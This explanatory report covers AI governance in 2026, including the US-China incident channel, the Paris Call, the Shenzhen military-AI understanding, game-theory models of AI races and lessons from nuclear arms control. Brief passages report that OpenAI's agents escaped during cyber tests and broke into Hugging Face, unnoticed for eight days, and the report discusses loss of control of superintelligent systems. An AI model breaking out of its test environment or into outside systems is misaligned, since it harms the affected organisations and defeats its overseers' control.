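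In Beijing that month, President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* notes that relations were tense. Twelve days earlier, US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of malicious campaigns to copy the output of American models, an accusation China called groundless.

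Xi then visited Washington. The White House and the Chinese State Council each announced that the countries had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

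Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November Bessent described plans for exchanges on testing advanced models before release, preserving human control and reporting serious incidents directly. He did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The following week, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operating and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. They had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear from public reports whether that round took place.

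Even with a working channel, governments can share only what they know. OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and no federal statute on frontier AI would have required it to tell the US government. Chinese rules exempt research that stays inside a company. For the US and China to warn each other reliably, their developers would first need to detect escapes quickly and be required to report them.

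### The Paris Call of 9 November

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Security. It contains the most detailed safety commitments of any of these texts, according to the account in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026):

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models. It will cover cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats.
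- Signatories will put evaluation results that are not sensitive into a public repository, in a standard format.
- Signatories will strengthen early warnings and notification of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism.
- Developers will disclose known risks, help qualified independent experts test their models, and have a way to shut the models down.
- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

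A developer that did all this would be easier to hold to account than most are now. But without a timetable or sanctions, a company could say for years that it was building a framework and never be in breach.

Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists six governments that signed the call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Macron claimed commitments "from everyone", but Britain, Japan and the United States took part in the meeting and are not on that list, and China did not take part. The call's reach therefore comes mainly from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, and both could honour it without their government's help.

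### The San Francisco Declaration

In a declaration announced on 15 November, the United States and nine partners agreed to protect the materials, components, ports, energy supplies and networks that AI depends on, and to work together against the theft or smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to strengthen technology supply chains. They will also set up working groups, and US officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to A News.

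The declaration is mostly about economic security. It could indirectly reduce severe risk by making models harder to steal, because someone who obtains a stolen model may remove its safeguards. It could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups, VOA reported.

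A day after the announcement, the US government also moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Chinese summary of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control.

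Bessent's own description is ambiguous. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The broader version would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the narrower one might allow thousands of them if a general ordered the operation. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained which operations count as major or how it would monitor compliance.

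Human involvement can also mean very little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike, for example, would have hardly any control over the decision.

The understanding still goes further than the one from 2024, in which the two countries agreed only that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Most wars never involve a nuclear decision, so a rule for other weapons would apply far more often, if both militaries followed it.

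### How deep the agreements go

| Agreement | Binding? | Verified? | Joined by both the US and China? | Aimed at severe risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Companies' promises in Seoul, 2024 | No | No | Companies from both | Yes |
| Paris summit declaration, 2025 | No | No | China only | Mostly not |
| Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Mostly not |
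| Network of AI security institutes | No | No | US only | Yes |
| UN panel and dialogue | No | No | Open to both, but the US opposed the panel's membership | Partly |
| US-China incident channel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call | No | Not yet, though it promises outside testing | Neither government, but US companies signed | Yes |
| San Francisco Declaration | No | No | US only | Indirectly |
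| Shenzhen understanding | No | No | Yes, by the US account | Yes |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but China has not signed it. The treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

The United States and China, which have the most important AI developers, have made the vaguest promises. Neither signed the Paris Call, which is specific about testing and liability, and the texts that both accepted say little about what either must do. This is partly because detailed rules burden these two countries more than they burden Norway. Another reason may be that their official dialogue was only about two months old when their presidents met in Shenzhen.

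The lack of binding terms and verification matters more for some agreements than for others. An incident channel can work without either, because in a crisis both sides would usually want to avoid an accidental war. A limit on autonomous weapons is harder to sustain without verification, because each military might gain an advantage by secretly ignoring it, and a general who suspects the other side of cheating has a reason to cheat as well. The Paris Call is somewhere in between, because its signatories all benefit if the others test carefully, but each one can save time by testing less.

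### What a communiqué can prove

There is little doubt that the two countries agreed to create the incident channel, because their September texts on it match so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording. The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is much weaker, because it comes from one American official in a television interview.

One government's account of an agreement should be read with care, because the other government's may differ. In September the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text continued to call it AI. That disagreement was harmless, but a similar one about which weapons need a human operator would be harmful.

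An agreed text also doesn't show that either government will act on it. The US and China already have a military hotline, and US officials have complained that China often does not answer, Republic World reports. A successful test call would be better evidence that the AI channel works, as would a real incident in which one government heard from the other before learning of it from the news.

The lack of a text also proves little. Governments may agree on more than they publish, especially about weapons, and an oral understanding lets two leaders change course without admitting they broke a promise. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to intervene in every dispute.

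### What governments want from global rules

The US government opposes what Trump calls "any form of globalist regulation". Its main argument is that American developers need to stay ahead. Bessent says attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. On this view, a global rule that slowed those laboratories would make the United States less safe, particularly if China did not follow it.

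Trump is open to some rules, however. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). But after Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also spoke of "joint guardrails". He has not said publicly what these guardrails would be.

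China presents itself as the supporter of cooperation. Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control and serve people's well-being. But China objects to measures that would stop it from catching up, and Sun told Republic World that China probably hopes the United States will distinguish between governing AI and containing Chinese technology. China also formed its own AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). It may therefore object less to blocs in general than to those that exclude it.

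Macron favours stronger international rules, but at the June meeting of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, he called specifically on democracies to work together. OpenAI's Altman similarly called there for an "international forum", according to WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supports more exchange on risk assessment but stresses that states can choose different ways to monitor models. UN Secretary-General Guterres wants a framework that includes everyone. This would address China's complaint about exclusive groups, but it would need the consent of the US government, which opposes global regulation.

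The hardest disagreement is about whether safety can be separated from the competition to lead in AI. American officials treat chip restrictions as protection against a dangerous rival, while China sees them as an attempt to hold it back. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Warning each other about accidents avoids most of this problem because it reveals little about how to build a better model.

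### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, in Miami in mid-December. They will have to divide their attention between AI, tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January. The wider summit may not add much. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda.

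The US and Chinese militaries have continued to hold talks. Officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. They are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). These contacts could help if an autonomous weapon fires by mistake.

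Britain will take over the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a leading topic of the discussions and offer the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, Libnanews reports.

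## Why competing developers and states may take too much risk

Several heads of AI companies have called for slower development while continuing to compete. They may be sincere, because a company or country that slows down alone may lose to its rivals without making the world much safer. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when competitors will take more risk than any of them wants and what kind of agreement would stop them.

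### Two rivals who can be careful or fast

Suppose two rivals are racing to build a powerful AI system, and each must choose to be careful or fast. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. A fast rival beats a careful one 90% of the time, while rivals who make the same choice have an even chance. The risk of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 22% if both are. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each rival an amount L. Each rival's expected payoff is therefore:

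(1 − risk) × chance of winning × 100 − risk × L

For example, if both are careful and L is 100, each rival's expected payoff is 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 47. The table shows one rival's payoff for three values of L.

| Choices | L = 100 | L = 300 | L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 47 | 43 | 39 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 61.5 | 31.5 | 1.5 |
| Careful against a fast rival | −6.5 | −36.5 | −66.5 |
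| Both fast | 17 | −27 | −71 |

When L is 100, each rival does better by being fast, whatever the other does. Being fast brings 61.5 instead of 47 against a careful rival, and 17 instead of −6.5 against a fast one. Both therefore hurry and end with 17, although both would have had 47 if they had been careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Promising to be careful doesn't solve it, because each rival would gain by breaking its promise. The rivals need enforcement, such as a penalty of 25 for being fast, which would make being careful the better choice whatever the other did.

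When L is 300, each rival prefers care if the other is careful (a payoff of 43 against 31.5) but speed if the other is fast (−27 against −36.5). Both may therefore hurry only because each fears that the other will. Inspections or a record of openness might give them the assurance they need to be careful. Partial assurance can be enough, because with these numbers care has the higher expected payoff for a rival who thinks there is more than about a 45% chance that the other will be careful.

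When L is 500, each rival does better by taking care whatever the other does, so they need neither enforcement nor assurance. This is true once L exceeds about 436, while the prisoner's dilemma ends at a lower L, about 212.

Leaders act on their own estimates of L. If one leader believes it is 500 and the other believes it is 100, the first will be careful, the second will be fast, and the risk will be 15%. Evidence that changed the second leader's mind could do as much good as a treaty. L includes only the rivals' own losses, so two countries in the prisoner's dilemma could be risking a disaster that does many times as much harm to the rest of the world.

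### How enmity and information affect a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams differ in skill and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the AI first, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing, from zero, where it doesn't care who wins, to one, where it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

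Suppose teams' skills can differ by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. For two teams with full enmity, the formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill, even their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if everyone knows everything. Information raises the risk here because a leader who sees a close rival drops precautions to stay ahead. Halving the enmity reduces the 33% and 42% risks to 19% and 23%. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams at full enmity who know nothing about anyone's skill, it is 60% rather than zero. The inputs are arbitrary, so the direction of each change matters more than the percentages.

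The finding about information depends on the assumption that the competitor with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. It calls a race *decisive* if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In a less decisive race, a rival gains little by skipping precautions, so both sides take more of them. Letting the rivals see each other's capabilities then makes the race safer than keeping them secret. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only if the race is highly decisive and the rivals are hostile.

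The Cold War offers examples of both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and US intelligence believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build long-range missiles. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that rush. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed Americans a real Soviet lead and made them hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it independently.

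### How rivals might slow down without a treaty

The two rivals in the example choose only once, while real developers can change speed when they see what others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

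The results resemble the three cases in the table. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader eventually pauses to let safety or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pausing can be stable. A firm can also decide to hold back now, with no government involved, because racing would lead everyone to race later. But such restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm with a secret internal model can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Developers do keep such models, so telling one another about them would probably help.

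Rivals are also rarely equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Besides situations like those in the table, it describes one in which the leader prefers to pause but the weaker state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Assurance from the leader would not stop the weaker state, which may need a penalty for racing or a share of the benefits if it pauses.

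Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in each state's interest if leaders are afraid enough of losing control, and they cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that this fear is growing. But polls are weak evidence of what leaders believe. The study has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

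### When a worse disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan looks at the end of a race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. One player deploys its system first, leaving the other behind, but both suffer if the system is unsafe.

Suppose the system is worth 30, deploying it costs 10, and there is an 80% chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each player loses 100. The player who deploys can expect 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −6. The other gains nothing but faces the same danger, so it can expect −20. Both would therefore rather deploy first, even at an expected loss. If each player would lose 1,000 instead, the payoffs fall to −186 and −200, but deploying first is still better by 14. The size of the loss doesn't affect the choice because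 both players face it whoever deploys. Tan calls the range of values where players prefer to deploy first despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

The harm from a disaster cancels out because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Tan defends this as a description of a race already under way. The harm no longer cancels out if waiting gives both players time to make their systems safer, or encourages the rival to wait too. It never cancels out in the careful-or-fast example, because a second fast rival raises the risk from 15% to 22%. Tan's result therefore strongly supports reaching an agreement early, and gives less support to the claim that agreement is impossible.

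Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer. If a player believes its system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first reduces the harm it expects by 10 units when a disaster would cause 100, and by 100 units when a disaster would cause 1,000. Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier is similar. It is sound if the company is right about its rivals, but several companies can believe at the same time that their rivals are less safe.

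Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to remove the suicide region completely, which Tan admits is impossible for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would help. The second is for the winner to share the prize. In the careful-or-fast example with L at 100, suppose the winner had to give the loser 40 of its 100. Care would then bring more than speed whether the rival was careful (47 against 34.3) or fast (20.7 against 17), so the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. The rivals would still have to trust that the winner would pay. *The IAEA Solution* describes a related bargain in which the weaker side gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

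### Why inspection can reveal too much

Inspection could give rivals the assurance they need, but it creates a security problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an arms control deal must let inspectors see enough to catch cheating without learning so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, which they could count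 through ordinary espionage.

Compliance with an AI agreement could be difficult to verify. An inspector who checks what a data centre is computing might learn how to train a better model or how to sabotage the building. Inspection technology that revealed only whether a rival was complying would ease this problem. Software is also harder to count than warships. Dual use adds another difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. The same chips might train a weapon system one month and run a hospital's software the next.

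### The case for racing to keep a lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject racing but first set out the case for it. It has four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it first will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough to dominate every other country.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Rivals are already racing or probably will.

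If all four are true, a country that holds back alone risks being permanently dominated by another, perhaps a dictatorship. The choice looks like the prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by assuming that states value relative capability more than absolute safety, because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and unsafe AI is a future one.

Supporters of racing also argue that faster progress would bring medical and economic benefits sooner, and that safety researchers need powerful models to study and work with. Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated safety research gives some support to the last point. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become very large.

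This view has influential supporters in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) doubts that agreement could be an alternative. He argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order and so do not share the American goal of stability.

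Opposed aims make cooperation harder, because a state that badly wants to change the balance of power will value winning more. But rivals can cooperate without sharing aims. In the careful-or-fast example, each side considers only its own outcome, and being careful can still be the better choice if the disaster would be bad enough for both.

### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could start a race and lose it. A race could also start a war, because a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. The danger they consider new is that people could lose control of a superintelligent system, in which case no country would win.

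The prize may also be smaller than supporters of racing assume. Some analysts think that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligent attacker, and that spies would soon copy any breakthrough. If the loser can recover, restraint is easier to sustain, as in the version of the example where the loser gets 40.

The assumption that rivals will race anyway is partly self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they argue that no opponent is certain to race and that each side influences the other. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. But Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to develop it with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plan is weaker evidence than a government programme would be, but American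 officials could reasonably worry about it.

A leader can sometimes keep its lead without going as fast as possible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader pauses, the follower has less and less to copy as it catches up, so it takes 12 months to close the gap. The leader could spend part of that year on safety research. But it could not pause indefinitely, and it would have much less time if the follower relied on its own research.

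The argument for racing is strongest if a small lead is decisive and the rival will not slow down no matter what. If either condition is false, a developer or state that races gives up safety for an advantage that may not last.

### Whether deterrence could replace an agreement

*Deterrence* means discouraging a rival by threatening to respond. The mildest threat is to start racing again. In Gan's model, two countries pause and watch each other for secret work, and each restarts if it detects the other's work in time. The threat weakens because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A secret project would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later, which leaves less time to respond.

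Close monitoring can make up for the lost time until it costs more than cooperation is worth. With Gan's numbers, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents cooperation from starting. These figures assume a six-month head start and compute that doubles every six months, so they are not forecasts, but they suggest that a long pause would need increasingly good monitoring or limits on adding chips.

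Fudenberg and Koh cite harsher proposals, from Hendrycks and colleagues and from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Such threats require no treaty or trust, but each country must be able to discover the other's dangerous projects in time. This brings back much of the inspection dilemma, because a hidden data centre is hard to threaten.

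Supporters of deterrence often cite nuclear weapons as a model, but Tan points out that waiting is safer in a nuclear standoff than in an AI race. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive as long as the other side also fears retaliation, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason both have to wait. In an AI race, waiting does not protect a state from a rival's uncontrolled system, and it may be impossible to retaliate against a winner with a decisive advantage. Sabotaging a rival's system before it is finished would avoid the need to retaliate later, but it would not prevent accidents in projects that neither side considers threatening.

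Deterrence could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. A government whose data centre failed during a crisis might have only hours to decide whether the cause was an accident or an attack. Deterrence could make an agreement more stable by punishing open attempts to break out of it. Without agreed limits, each side would have to guess which projects the other would attack.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

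The results of all these models depend on the probability of disaster, and estimates of it differ widely. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk if states race, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Gan uses 75% for development at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and also tries 25%. Both the survey answers and the scenario's figure are judgements.

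Even less is known about how much speed adds to the risk. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests in July before it understood why its agents had escaped, which suggests that haste can undermine precautions, but one case can't show how much risk haste adds. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. Decisiveness matters because it affects both how tempting it is to cut corners and whether openness would help.

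Gan's six-month lag is easier to compare with evidence, and it falls within the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI measured between Chinese open-weight models and closed ones. But AISI measured only public models on cyber tasks, and the gap between the best internal systems could be larger or smaller.

The hardest input to observe may be how much leaders believe a disaster would harm them. A government might exaggerate its fear to persuade a rival to slow down, or hide it to look determined.

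## How states have controlled nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Rival states have several times agreed to limit dual-use technologies that could kill millions of people. The history of their treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons shows what governments were willing to accept, how some cheated and how others found out. It is useful evidence about whether states could control AI, although AI differs from all three technologies.

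### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some American officials wanted to give up that monopoly. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the government published in March, proposed an international agency that would control the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous nuclear activity itself. The report warned that an agency without technical work of its own would not know enough to recognise new threats. The plan relied on openness rather than immediate punishment, according to an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

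Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch added fixed penalties for violations such as secretly owning a bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that he also wanted to stop countries from using their UN veto to escape those penalties. Under his plan, the United States would keep its own bombs until the whole system was working.

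The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project first, then trust the United States to disarm later. It proposed banning the bombs before setting up any system of control, and the United States refused. The Soviet Union abstained when the American plan was put to a vote on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed within months, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

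Historians disagree about why the plan failed. Hatz (2025) summarizes two explanations in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who studied the years 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, blame growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on the plan's terms, which looked to the Soviet Union like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A more pessimistic view is that the terms hardly mattered, because the Soviet Union was already building a bomb as fast as it could and Stalin might have refused any plan that stopped him.

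Nobody tested the pessimistic view by offering better terms. But if the order of the steps even partly caused the failure, an AI agreement that froze the current American lead would probably fail for the same reason, since China already objects to measures that would stop it from catching up.

In 1947 the Soviet Union also proposed a more modest bargain. It closely resembled the treaty most of the world later adopted, according to a former adviser to the French delegation writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986). Governments took another 21 years to agree on that treaty.

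### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a pair of teleprinter links. The agreement did not limit weapons or require inspectors. The incident channel that the United States and China have agreed to create for AI has much the same purpose as the hotline.

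In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect an explosion from far away. It didn't ban underground tests, which were easier to confuse with earthquakes. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to resolve doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union offered three at most. They settled for a treaty that required no inspections.

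The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it covered only tests that the signatories could observe from home. They went on testing underground for decades, and the arms race continued. A similar approach to AI might cover the construction of very large data centres, which are hard to hide, but not what the computers inside are doing.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had already tested nuclear weapons, to keep them for the time being. Every other country that joined promised never to acquire any. In return, those countries would get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

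The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 and it opened in 1957, before the treaty existed but more than a decade after the first bombs. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, writes that Eisenhower wanted to limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the post-war order. She adds that governments adopted the controls that enough of them would accept, not the most foolproof ones.

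President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The treaty is part of the reason the number is so low, along with the cost of a bomb and the protection that the United States offered its allies.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in keeping other countries out. The United States and China have not reached a similar understanding about AI. If they did, other countries might resent a rule that let two states keep what everyone else had to give up. The treaty has drawn that complaint since 1968, particularly because the five nuclear states it recognizes have not disarmed.

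### How inspectors account for plutonium

The IAEA's *safeguards* are a system of accounting and inspection that should reveal whether a country is diverting nuclear material from civilian use. They depend on the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a first bomb, allowing for losses during production. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the type of atom that sustains a chain reaction.

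The agency also sets itself deadlines for detecting that a significant quantity has gone missing. They reflect how long a country would need to turn the material into part of a weapon:

- One month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor.
- Three months for plutonium that is still inside used reactor fuel.
- One year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

Inspectors account for nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Suppose a plant starts a month with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. The books should show 520 kg. If the inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Some of it may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be slightly wrong, or someone may have taken it.

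Measurement error is therefore a serious problem for safeguards. If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the typical error in their balance can't exceed about 2.4 kg. If the error is 1% of the plutonium that passes through, the method works for only about 240 kg at a time. A large plant that separates 8,000 kg a year would have a typical error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, in a yearly balance. Even a monthly balance would have an error of nearly 7 kg. Inspectors at such plants therefore also use cameras, seals and frequent visits, which make it harder to remove plutonium unseen.

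The closest thing AI has to the 8 kg threshold for plutonium is a threshold for training compute, like the ones in EU and Californian law. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, while developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to revise its threshold regularly, and its members would have to accept each revision.

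Good accounting also does little to detect a plant that nobody has declared. Iran began secret nuclear work in the late 1990s, and an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed it in 2002. Once the agency knew where to look, it found that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA can't punish anyone itself. It reports to its board of 35 countries, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council.

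The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, which in 2015 accepted limits on its nuclear program and intensive inspections in exchange for relief. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the IAEA found Iran complying at first even after the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to break the limits as American sanctions increased. Inspectors had monitored Iran's compliance effectively, but they could not keep the governments in the deal. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

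### Missile treaties between the superpowers

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union verified early limits on their missiles mostly by satellite. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and each side let the other's inspectors visit its bases and watch the gates of a missile factory. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

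Inspectors sometimes had to tell a banned missile from a permitted one. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked identical from the outside to the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles carried their warheads differently, so experts built a detector that could distinguish them by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this case with AI. Both sides could check a neutron count against an objective standard, but there is not yet a way to measure an AI model's dangers that experts everywhere would accept.

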